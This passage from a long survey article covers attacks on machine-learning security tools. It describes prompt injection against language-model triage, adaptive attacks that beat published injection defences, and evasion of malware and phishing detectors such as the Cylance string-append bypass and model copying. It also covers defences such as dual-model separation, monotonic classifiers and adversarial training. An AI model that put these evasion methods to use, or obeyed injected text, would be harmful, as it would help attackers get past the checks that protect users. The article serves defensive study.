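A tree ensemble doesn't interpret text as instructions or claims, so added text can affect it only by changing the features it measures. Choi and colleagues also ran their altered files through Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus product, which missed 10 (26%) of the 39 files it had originally detected. The loss for Gemini was 86%, while the other two models gave no outright benign verdicts. The comparison is uneven because the attack targeted language models, and Defender's losses were a side effect of the changes to the files. An attack built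 for conventional detectors, such as GAMMA, might well reverse the order.

Language models seem to do better when attackers merely reword a message. In *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of spam text messages, the language model Mixtral was 95.9% accurate on the original spam and between 95.9% and 99.5% accurate on manipulated versions, while conventional classifiers lost accuracy. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) found the same pattern for phishing emails that a language model had rephrased. A conventional text classifier relies heavily on particular words, so it can miss a familiar scam in new wording. A language model is better at recognising the scam because it can follow meaning, but this ability also makes it vulnerable to false explanations.

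### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The three experiments on security tools used injections that the researchers had written in advance. Real attackers can revise theirs, and published defences have done badly against attackers who do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested two prompt-based defences, one that marks which text to trust and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites another study in which adaptive attacks beat all eight published defences tested, each more than half of the time.

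*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups to try to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This method can't be applied directly to security triage, because a filter that can find a known secret in a reply can't tell whether a verdict of "benign" is wrong when that is the correct verdict for most files.

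An adaptive attacker needs feedback, but someone who plants text in a company's logs normally doesn't see the summary the model produces. That attacker could still test attacks on the same commercial model, though without knowing the company's exact prompt.

Developers now publish figures on how well their models resist prompt injection. OpenAI reported on 7 October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August (TechRepublic, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a web-browsing agent, and VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without added safeguards and 0.5% with them. Both companies released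 newer models in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The two companies' figures can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and attacks differ. Results also depend heavily on the attacker's strength. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find injections, and it succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. These tests mostly measure whether hostile text can make an agent do something its user didn't want, so a model could score very well on them and still accept a false explanation of a malicious file.

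### Many cheap attempts

A low success rate per attempt protects a defender only if the attacker can make few attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p=1\%$, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 63%. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, an attacker reaches an even chance of success after 24 attempts, and at 0.5%, after 139. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can easily make that many attempts.

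Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. In tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The formula predicts a 79% success rate after eight attempts, but the measured rate didn't reach 78.6% until the 200th. Apparently, nearly every attempt fails in some situations, while in others one succeeds quickly. Even with safeguards, the success rate still rose to 57.1% after 200 attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure could also do better than the formula predicts.

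The same arithmetic can favour the defender. A phisher needs only one email to get through, but an intruder who leaves ten log entries may need the model to misjudge all ten. Pandey and Bhujang measured a 68% attack success rate for labelling without a defence. At that rate, if the misjudgements were independent, the model would misjudge all ten entries about 2% of the time. That protection disappears if one injection can corrupt a summary of the whole batch.

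### Separating instructions from data

Since no prompt reliably keeps instructions and data apart, some designs enforce the separation in the software around the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes several patterns, including the dual-model pattern, which uses a privileged language model and a quarantined one. The privileged model receives the user's instructions, plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but cannot use tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass along without seeing what they contain.

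For example, when an employee reports a suspicious email, the privileged model plans to extract the sender's domain, look it up in a database and open a ticket with the result. The quarantined model reads the email and stores the domain in a variable, and ordinary code looks it up. Text hidden in the email might make the quarantined model store the wrong domain, but it can't add a step to the plan, such as forwarding the employee's mailbox to the attacker.

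In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a guarantee of this kind, called noninterference. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their untrusted text, the results that the policy protects must have the same probabilities in both, leaving aside whether the program finishes. On a test suite of banking tasks, an agent built this way resisted attack in 1,294 of 1,296 attacked runs.

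An agent is less useful when its plan cannot depend on what it reads, because it can't follow up an unexpected clue, such as a second suspicious link in the reported email, unless the plan allowed for it. Garby found that switching on the policy checks in CaMeL, a leading dual-model system, halved its usefulness on the banking tasks. Garby's own agent, with enforcement always on, was about as useful as CaMeL without its checks, so the loss seems to depend partly on the design.

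Users sometimes want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as the repair steps in a vendor's security notice. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that any policy flexible enough to allow this must correctly identify the instructions inside the data, which brings back much of the original problem. According to the paper, separating instructions from data should stop a large share of injections but not all of them.

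For security tools, the bigger gap in this defense is judgment manipulation, because separation limits what hostile text can make a system do but doesn't make the quarantined model's verdict correct. If the privileged model's plan is to close every alert that the quarantined model labels benign, a false explanation in the log can still get an alert closed without any breach of the system's policy. Choi and colleagues therefore also propose separating verified facts from claims. If a file contains a claim that it comes from a well-known company, ordinary code can check the digital signature and label the claim as verified, unverified or contradicted before the model reads it.

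## Evidence from deployed products, incidents and practitioners

Most of the experiments so far attacked models that researchers had trained or set up themselves. A commercial product has other filters around its model, its vendor can release a fix, and real attackers choose whichever attack suits them.

### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes a way to get most malicious programs past Cylance, an antivirus product built around a neural network. The product ran on customers' computers, so anyone who bought it had an encrypted copy of the model. Skylight Cyber's researchers switched on detailed logging, which showed each file's score, from −1000 (malicious) to +1000 (benign). They then found the function that calculated the score and called it from a small program of their own, so they could test as many files as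 they liked.

Cylance's software measured 7,000 features of each file, some of which depended on whether it contained particular strings of text. The software could also override the network's verdict for a short list of program families, including the video game Rocket League. The researchers guessed that Cylance had later retrained the network to accept the game, which would have biased it towards the game's strings. They added about 5 MB of these strings to the end of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, and its score rose from −852 to 999.

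The researchers then cut the addition to the 60 KB of strings that the model recognised. When they appended these strings several times, the product marked 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) as benign. That count includes any files it had already missed before the change. Although the researchers had the whole network and could have computed its gradient, they looked for an influential feature that was easy to add.

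Loeb (2019) reported in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not warned the vendor before publishing. Within three days, Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company added checks for tampered features, changed the model to detect when some features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

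CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that the bypass succeeded about 85% of the time in Skylight's tests and 50% in Cylance's own. The centre considered the attack low-effort either way, since an attacker only had to append text. It also expected the features left after the repair to give attackers enough room for manipulation, but it based this on attacks in other fields and had not tested the repaired product.

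A file that gets past the model may still be stopped by the other components BlackBerry mentioned, but nothing stopped the altered programs that Skylight Cyber had run on virtual machines protected by Cylance. In September 2019, Skylight added that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance told Skylight that it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight could not verify this.

### Copying a model from its answers

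Proofpoint's email filter ran on servers that outsiders couldn't inspect, but it wrote its spam scores into the headers of the emails it processed. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, collected scored emails and trained a copy of the scoring model on them. They obtained the scores by sending many emails through the filter, according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. An attacker can study such a copy privately to learn which words improve a score, then use those words in a real message.

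The US National Vulnerability Database listed the problem in March 2020. Its entry, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), says that the copy could help attackers write malicious emails that receive favourable scores, but gives no success rate for delivering them.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that every version of the company's email protection product was affected but rates the severity as low (3.7 out of 10). The copied score was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient, and Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. The company added that the attack relied on customers' mail systems returning messages sent to invalid addresses without removing the scores from the headers. It advised customers to reject such messages at the start and said they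 could also remove the scores.

Proofpoint had good reasons to doubt that the copy would help attackers deliver much spam, but nobody appears to have published a test against the complete filter. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a model can be copied than that the copy can be used to evade the product.

Researchers also tested an attack on Kaspersky's antimalware software, which extracted features from files on the user's computer and sent them to a model on Kaspersky's servers. According to MITRE, the researchers reverse engineered the local software to identify these features, used the product to label a collection of files, and trained a substitute model on those labels. They then used gradients to alter malware until the substitute accepted it, and most of the altered files also evaded Kaspersky's model. The attack required a copy of the product and a large collection of files,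 but no access to the model itself.

Rigaki (2025), in *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, studied how few queries such copying needs. Many earlier attacks had assumed unlimited queries or a numerical score. Rigaki copied four antivirus products with 4,000 queries each, choosing the most informative files to submit, and compared these copies with ones made from 140,000 queries, 35 times as many.

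Rigaki then used the copies to guide two existing attacks that alter malware, one of them GAMMA, the attack used in EXE-Bench. Rigaki tested the altered files on the products with and without an internet connection, which a product may use to consult the vendor's servers. Another of Rigaki's methods, MEME, combines copying and evasion. It uses a limited number of queries to improve the copy and trains a reinforcement learning agent to evade detection, mostly against the copy. Rigaki tested MEME on three malware classifiers and one antivirus product and concluded that attackers can produce evasive malware with few queries. To avoid misuse, Rigaki released neither the copies nor the malware.

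### Do real attackers compute gradients?

These tests show what skilled researchers can do to a product, but *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simpler tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial machine learning a low priority. It reasons that attackers will choose whichever working method takes the least money and effort, so defenders should prepare for simple, inexpensive methods before sophisticated ones.

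The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. Such detectors often check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's website. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) note in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that some companies had begun to use these detectors in their products.

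In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. Apruzzese and colleagues published screenshots of 100 pages that they considered evasive. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which reproduces a MITRE record of what appears to be the same case, lists the most common tricks as changing the style of the company's name (25 times), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). The counts for all the tricks add up to 147, so if they cover the same 100 pages, some pages used more than one. These changes got past the model that compares logos, but other parts of the system still caught the pages.

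This sample is biased in favour of the argument because it contains only pages the detector was unsure about. An attacker with a good copy of the model could have kept altering a page until the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence, and the experts would never have seen that page. The sample therefore shows that simple tricks are common, but not that sophisticated ones are rare.

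In a second case study, Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as a series of layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block large-scale activity, including repeated probing, and few events reach the deep learning model at the end. An attack that could fool one model might therefore be blocked before reaching it. The filter's decision depends on several layers and comes with a delay, so an attacker can't easily tell which change affected it.

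Their third case was a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure an attack's effort by counting queries, which leaves out the time people spend thinking, so a criminal in a hurry might have preferred the 608-query attack.

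The same team reviewed 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of the 88 on adversarial machine learning, 78 considered only deep learning, and only three gave any cost in dollars. These papers therefore provide little evidence about the choice that the economic argument depends on. The team could not yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients, so its conclusion is more cautious than the paper's title.

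Attackers can also avoid the model altogether. *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* reports that 75% of victims reach a phishing page before it appears on blocklists, the lists of known bad addresses that browsers check. A phisher who moves quickly to new addresses can benefit from that delay without fooling any model. Attackers can also exploit the software around a model. Anley's *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, a paper from the security consultancy NCC Group, explains that several common file formats for trained models can contain code that runs when someone loads the model, so an attacker who supplies such a file may be able to take over the whole machine.

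### Incident records up to 2026

The incident records have grown since 2022 but are still short. Trend Micro counted only 31 case studies accepted into ATLAS between 2020, when it started, and 2025. Cunningham (2026) describes an expansion that added more cases and a filter for how mature each technique is. ATLAS now labels techniques "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", which helps separate what researchers have shown from what attackers have done.

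Many of the cases are not crimes at all. In ten consecutive entries that include the Proofpoint and Kaspersky tests, researchers or hired test teams carried out at least six. Three others involved people who were plainly acting against the system's owners:

- Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive messages, partly through a "repeat after me" command. Tay learned from its conversations, so this was poisoning.
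- Someone uploaded a malicious software package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Computers that installed it sent the attacker private files.
- A man claimed unemployment benefits in California under stolen identities. He photographed himself in wigs, put the pictures on forged driving licences and passed some of the identity checks.

None of these attackers needed to compute gradients. The man who wore wigs didn't need the face-matching model to make a mistake, since the selfie and the licence showed the same person. In the tenth case, someone typed instructions into a mathematics website that used a language model and got the site to reveal a secret key. These entries are weak evidence about how criminals deal with malware detectors in 2026, because they are older and most of the systems were not security products.

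More recent research mostly repeats the original claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* states that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and does not report a new search.

The economic argument depends on how much work an attack takes, and that has changed. Skylight's researchers had to read obfuscated code, find a useful function and write a program to call it. AI agents can now help with this work. Rigaki compared language models with reinforcement learning agents as attackers in simulated networks. The reinforcement learning agents needed thousands of practice runs, while existing language models could plan attacks without any. Rigaki also trained a smaller model, Hackphyr, that an attacker could run on modest hardware without depending on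 a commercial service.

These agents attacked networks and were not trying to evade detectors, but they show why a 2022 ranking of attacks by effort may no longer hold. If an agent can copy a detector and search for a bypass overnight, the rule that attackers choose the method requiring the least effort implies that such attacks will become more common. The same rule was originally used to explain why there were so few. The agent may not need gradients, since a random search may be enough.

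### What practitioners report

Surveys can reach companies that never publish their incidents. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports an anonymous survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Respondents described what outsiders could do with their systems, such as read the training data, submit inputs or see outputs. The paper compares their answers with what six common types of attack require, including poisoning, backdoors, evasion and model stealing.

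All six attacks were possible in some of the companies, but research tended to give attackers too much access. Poisoning studies let the attacker change a larger share of the training data than most companies would allow, and studies of black-box evasion and model stealing let the attacker make too many queries. Outsiders could usually either submit inputs and see the outputs or do neither.

Some published attacks stay within these limits, such as Rigaki's, which used 4,000 queries, and a poisoning attack in which 250 poisoned documents were enough for language models of every size tested. Grosse and colleagues also point out that the mismatch doesn't make companies safe, because low-budget attacks exist.

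Their sample is also limited because the team recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and the participants built many kinds of AI systems, not only security products. The questions about outsiders' access also leave out attackers who break in first. In one exercise that MITRE records, a test team entered a network with a valid account, copied the model and its training data, and prepared an attack offline that then worked on the live system. An attacker inside a network can thus gain the full knowledge of a model that looks unrealistic in a survey of public access.

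An earlier survey by Grosse and colleagues had found cases of both poisoning and evasion in practice, but many practitioners still considered evasion irrelevant to them. The conference talk *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, 2024) lists three of their reasons: they controlled access to their data, evasion did not matter for their application, or they doubted that anyone would attack. The first two reasons can be sound. The third depends on being able to tell when an attack has happened, which many organisations may be unable to do. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models.

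### Attacks that leave no record

A crude attack is easier to notice than a carefully optimised one, so records can make the optimised kind look much rarer than it is. Suppose that 10% of attacks on detectors are optimised, and that defenders notice and record 20% of the crude attacks but only 1% of the optimised ones. The optimised share of the record is then

$$\frac{0.10\times0.01}{0.10\times0.01+0.90\times0.20}\approx0.55\%.$$

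A collection of 100 recorded attacks would have about a 57% chance of containing no optimised attack. The rates behind this figure are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that finding no optimised attacks in such a collection is weak evidence that they don't occur.

Incident records probably understate how many attacks are attempted, because some steps of an attack leave almost no trace and vendors decide what to disclose. ATLAS gives only the label "Feasible" to searching journals and conference papers to learn how a target organisation uses AI, although it would be surprising if no attacker had ever done it. The Cylance and Proofpoint cases became public because outsiders announced them, and a vendor that finds a similar weakness itself can fix it without telling anyone. Published product tests probably overstate how often products fail, because a successful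 bypass gets researchers more attention than a failed one.

Product tests and laboratory studies both show that determined testers can evade a model. Text copied from a game defeated Cylance in much the same way that GAMMA's harmless material defeated most of the neural networks in EXE-Bench. Research and incident records suggest that different attacks matter, since research concentrates on optimised changes while the records contain many blurred logos and forged documents.

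For phishing, the most likely explanation is that crude methods are good enough. Blurring a logo takes almost no effort, and a phisher can try thousands of pages and profit from the few that get through. Other filters around the model also stop many of the pages that evade it, so a better attack on the model alone may not help the phisher much.

The explanation is less convincing for malware. A malware author can test files on an offline copy of an antivirus product and release only a file that passes. The vendor never sees the failed attempts, and if the released file goes undetected, nobody has a reason to examine it. Even if an analyst finds it later, they may not be able to tell from the added strings whether the author guessed them, copied Skylight's method or computed a gradient.

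## Detectors built to resist manipulation

Malware authors can keep altering a file in private until it evades detection, so several teams have designed detectors on which the easiest alterations have little or no effect. Most of these designs also detect a smaller share of ordinary malware, so each has to be judged by both the protection it adds and the accuracy it loses.

### Features that are hard to change

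Every class of model that Gimenez and colleagues tested became more robust when they replaced the thousands of EMBER features with 40 hand-picked ones. Picking them took an expert who knew what attackers can do to a Windows program. The team also tried an automatic method that needs only examples. They compared the features of 1,033 attacked programs with those of the originals and removed every feature whose value had dropped in at least one of them.

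A random forest trained on the remaining features withstood the attacks on every sample in the test, up from 81.0% of samples before, and its AUC fell only from 96.2% to 95.2%. Both results are slightly better than the same model's with the 40 hand-picked features. But the method finds only the weaknesses that appear in its examples, so an attack that lowers some other feature could still succeed.

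Using only features that attackers can't change isn't realistic, because attackers can change almost anything a detector measures in a file by adding enough useless material. Removing material is harder. Removing an imported function, for example, generally requires the source code, which criminals who rent malware from its developers may not have. Many features are therefore easy to increase but hard to decrease, and a detector can exploit this.

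### Why additions cannot evade a monotonic classifier

A monotonic classifier's suspicion score never falls when a feature rises. Gimenez and colleagues proved that attackers can't evade such a classifier if they can't lower any of a program's features. Let $z$ be a malicious program and $z'$ the same program after the attacker changes it. As before, $\varphi$ turns a program into features. The classifier $f$ turns those features into a score, and the detector flags the program if the score reaches the threshold $\tau$.

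1. None of the attacker's changes lowers a feature, so every feature of $z'$ is at least as high as the same feature of $z$.
2. The score never falls when features rise, so $f(\varphi(z')) \ge f(\varphi(z))$.
3. If the detector flagged the original, then $f(\varphi(z)) \ge \tau$. It follows that $f(\varphi(z')) \ge \tau$, and the detector flags the altered program too.

The proof doesn't depend on the size of the change, so it covers an attacker who adds megabytes of harmless code, a case the smoothing certificates can't realistically cover.

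Suppose a detector gives two points for each imported function that can write to another program's memory and one point for each encrypted section, and flags programs with at least five points. Malware with two such functions and one encrypted section scores five. If its author adds 1,000 harmless functions, the score is still five. An ordinary linear model might subtract 0.01 points for each harmless function, which would lower the score to −5.

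The guarantee fails if a feature is a proportion. Suppose the detector instead flags any program in which at least 25% of the imported functions are suspicious. It flags malware with 6 suspicious functions out of 20, or 30%. If the attacker adds 10 harmless functions, the share falls to 6 out of 30, or 20%, and the malware passes. The detector is still monotonic, because a higher share never makes a program look safer, but adding harmless functions lowers the share, whereas it would not lower a count of suspicious functions.

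Some of the EMBER features are proportions of this kind, and the monotonic constraint gave no protection on them. Monotonic boosted trees withstood the attacks on only 73.5% of samples, slightly fewer than ordinary boosted trees did. The monotonic network also did worse than the ordinary one.

### Every robust detector can be rewritten this way

Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier working on suitably transformed features. A simplified version of the argument gives each program a new feature that is 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 if not. If the detector is robust, no change available to the attacker can turn a 1 into a 0. A classifier that flags every program with a 1 is therefore monotonic and gives the same verdicts as the original detector.

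The published proof requires that the attacker's changes never lower the detector's score. This condition is slightly stricter than robustness requires, because a score can fall without crossing the threshold that changes the verdict.

The converse means that monotonic designs don't rule out any robust detector, provided that the developer can transform the features first. It doesn't help the developer find good features, though, because the new feature in this argument is the finished detector.

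The team's own design, ERDALT, learns such a transformation from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with an equivalent function. The count of calls to CreateFile falls by one and the count for the other function rises by one, so neither count is safe by itself, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer is linear, and training pushes it towards combinations of features, like this sum, that none of the example attacks lower. The layers above it are monotonic.

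If each kind of change alters the features by a fixed amount $\delta_i$, the first layer $L$ responds to a series of changes with

$$L(\delta_1+\cdots+\delta_n)=L(\delta_1)+\cdots+L(\delta_n)\ge 0,$$

because each term on the right is at least zero. The guarantee holds only if the examples include every kind of change that attackers can make. Each kind must also have the same effect on every file, which isn't true of proportions. Adding ten harmless functions changes the share of suspicious ones far more in a small program than in a large one.

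The table compares these defences and adversarial training on the EMBER features. Each defence learned from the same 1,033 attacked programs. "Robust" is the share of samples for which every attack failed.

| Defence | Model | AUC before | AUC after | Robust before | Robust after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Random forest | 96.2% | 95.2% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Feature selection | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 100% |
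| Feature selection | Monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Random forest | 96.2% | 97.6% | 81.0% | About 95% |
| Adversarial training | Boosted trees | 97.5% | 97.6% | 75.0% | About 95% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 91.6% | 93.0% | 82.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | Neural network | 91.6% | 85.5% | 82.0% | 100% |

With 200 samples per model, a model that scores 100% could still have a true evasion rate of about 1.5%. The attacks also came from a single toolkit, so the scores don't show how the defences would handle a kind of change missing from the examples. Only the monotonic trees have a proof to support their 100% score, and it covers only changes that don't lower any selected feature.

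Most of ERDALT's benefit came from its first layer. Adding only that layer to the ordinary network raised its robustness from 82.0% to 91.0% and its AUC to 94.3%. Adding the monotonic layers as well raised robustness to 96.0% but lowered the AUC to 93.0%.

### What monotonicity costs

On the 40 hand-picked features, the monotonic network withstood every attack, but its AUC was only 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network and 50% for guessing. Given one malicious file and one harmless file, the monotonic network would rank the harmless one as more likely to be malicious about three times in ten.

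A likely reason is that a low value for some of the 40 features can be a sign of malware. Large, harmless programs often import many functions, while malware that hides its code in compressed form may show only a few. An ordinary model can learn that a low count is suspicious, but a monotonic model is designed not to, because an attacker could then add imports to look safer. More generally, a monotonic model can never treat the presence of a feature as evidence that a file is harmless.

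Researchers have known since at least 2018 that requiring a malware detector to be monotonic can reduce its accuracy. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, started with a fully monotonic network and then loosened the restriction to recover accuracy. Incer, Theodorides and Afroz (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, kept the restriction and tested their classifier on a collection of more than a million programs. It caught 62% of malware in a time-ordered test at a 1% false-positive rate. They put the loss at about 13% compared with an unrestricted classifier, which would therefore have caught about 71% if the 13% is relative, or 75% if it is in percentage points.

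Microsoft adopted the idea in its Defender security product, explaining that attackers would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic model. A vendor can also run a monotonic model beside an ordinary one and block a file if either flags it. Adding content to a file that the monotonic model catches then can't get it past the product, but the product also produces both models' false alarms.

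Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tried to reduce the drawbacks of making Android malware detectors resistant to manipulation. A detector such as Drebin describes an app as a set of text strings. A linear model adds up one weight per string, and the first layer of an ordinary neural network does much the same. If a suspicious string adds 3 to the total and each harmless string subtracts 0.5, an attacker can bring the total down to −0.5 by adding seven harmless strings.

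Their detector, MalSets, takes the largest value instead of the total, and in this example the largest value remains 3. It first uses a general-purpose text encoder and a small network to convert each string into 200 numbers. For each of the 200 positions, it then keeps the highest number found in any string. If $S$ is the app's original set of strings and $o$ is the set that the attacker adds, the value at position $j$ becomes

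$$r_j(S\cup o)=\max\big(r_j(S),\,r_j(o)\big)\ge r_j(S).$$

A final layer without negative weights combines the 200 values into a score, so an attacker can't lower the score by adding strings. When Herzog and colleagues allowed negative weights in this layer, an attacker could lower the score by raising the values with negative weights, and a white-box attack succeeded 96.5% of the time.

The detectors were trained on apps from 2021, updated every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table gives the F1 scores (out of 100) without an attack, and the success rate of the white-box attack against the ordinary version of each design. The attack never succeeded against a monotonic version.

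| Design | F1, ordinary | Evaded, ordinary | F1, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5 | 100% | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 100% | 23.9 |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5 | 100% | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 96.5% | 38.4 |

Monotonicity reduced MalSets' F1 score by about a fifth and the neural network's by almost two-thirds. MalSets still scored higher than ten of the twelve existing detectors, though the best of the twelve, DRMD, reached 43.6. Restricting only DeepDrebin's output layer worked worse than restricting the whole network or none of it. Its F1 score fell to 17.5, and the attack still succeeded every time.

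MalSets probably loses less accuracy because it can use any string, including ones that first appeared after training. If a harmless app has every feature that a monotonic detector uses from a malicious app, the detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score. Herzog and colleagues found such a harmless app for 32% of malware when detectors used only a fixed list of 10,000 strings, but for only 3% when they used every string.

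They also let the attacker alter all malware during the monthly updates, so the altered apps entered the training data. MalSets still scored 38.4. The version with negative weights learned from the altered apps and recovered to 36.7, but fell to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep those apps from being chosen for labelling. MalSets would be the better choice if most malware authors added harmless code, but if few did, it would sacrifice almost ten points of F1 for protection that is rarely needed.

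Monotonicity also protects only against attacks that add features to an app. DroidBreaker, for example, can disguise an app's existing components, which could hide the strings that raise its score. Monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning either, since an attacker could add malicious-looking features to harmless training apps.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't restrict the form of the model. In its usual form, the defender looks for model settings $\theta$ that solve

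$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x'\in\Delta(x)}\ell\big(h_\theta(x'),y\big)\right].$$

The inner part is an attack that searches the permitted versions $\Delta(x)$ of a training example for the one on which the model $h_\theta$ performs worst. The outer part adjusts the model to do better on the versions the attack finds. The result depends on what $\Delta(x)$ contains and how thoroughly the attack searches it.

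Defenders would like to train on attacks on feature values because these run much faster than attacks on working files. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether such training protects against realistic attacks in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. For Windows malware, a realistic attack called AIMED took about 45 seconds per example because it had to build each file and check in an isolated environment that it still worked. A gradient attack on the features took 0.002 seconds. At those speeds, generating 1,500 training examples takes about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with the gradient attack.

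Retraining on examples that were quick to generate barely helped in this case. A random forest caught 76.3% of the files that AIMED had altered before hardening, 76.8% after retraining on 1,500 gradient examples, and 95.2% after retraining on 1,500 AIMED examples. The AIMED examples also slightly improved accuracy on ordinary files. Retraining on examples from a feature-space attack that respected known rules about Windows files worked no better than using the gradient examples, and increasing the number of quickly generated examples to 6,000 made no difference.

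On one dataset of network traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), a neural network detected none of the manipulated traffic before hardening and all of it after training on gradient examples, which take little computation to produce. Training on the realistic attack gave the same result. That attack kept the features consistent with one another but didn't send any packets, so the success may not carry over fully to a live network. In text classification, training on misspelled words gave only partial protection against attackers who used synonyms.

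Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the directions in which the attacks moved the features. In the botnet data, the low-compute attacks and the realistic attacks had similar directions, with average angles of about 14 to 28 degrees between them. Both mostly changed the number of bytes sent from one port. In the malware data, the angle was about 67 degrees, and AIMED moved files much further. A defender can therefore make a few realistic examples first and check whether the low-compute ones resemble them.

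In Gimenez and colleagues' comparison, which used attacks on real files, adversarial training raised the robustness of both ordinary tree ensembles to about 95% without lowering their AUC. However, training and testing used the same kinds of attack, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to new kinds.

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested hardened Android detectors against other attackers. Replicant is a reinforcement learning agent that, at each step, either adds a piece of harmless code to an app or submits the app to the detector. It loses a point for each addition and each failed submission, and receives a large reward when the app passes. The agent trains on a substitute detector and then needs only the target's verdicts. Across 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, it evaded detection 78.8% of the time within 20 queries.

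To harden the detectors, the team also gave the agent the detector's scores. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new agent against the current detector and added every app that evaded it to the training data. They hardened a second set of detectors in the same way, but with the greedy transplantation attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which always picks the addition that most helps an app evade detection. The table shows results averaged over seven detectors. The F1 scores are for the first month after training and for the following three years.

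| Hardened with | Evaded by Replicant | Evaded by transplantation | F1, first month | F1, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 80.4 | 26.7 |
| Replicant | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8 | 29.5 |
| Transplantation | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3 | 27.8 |

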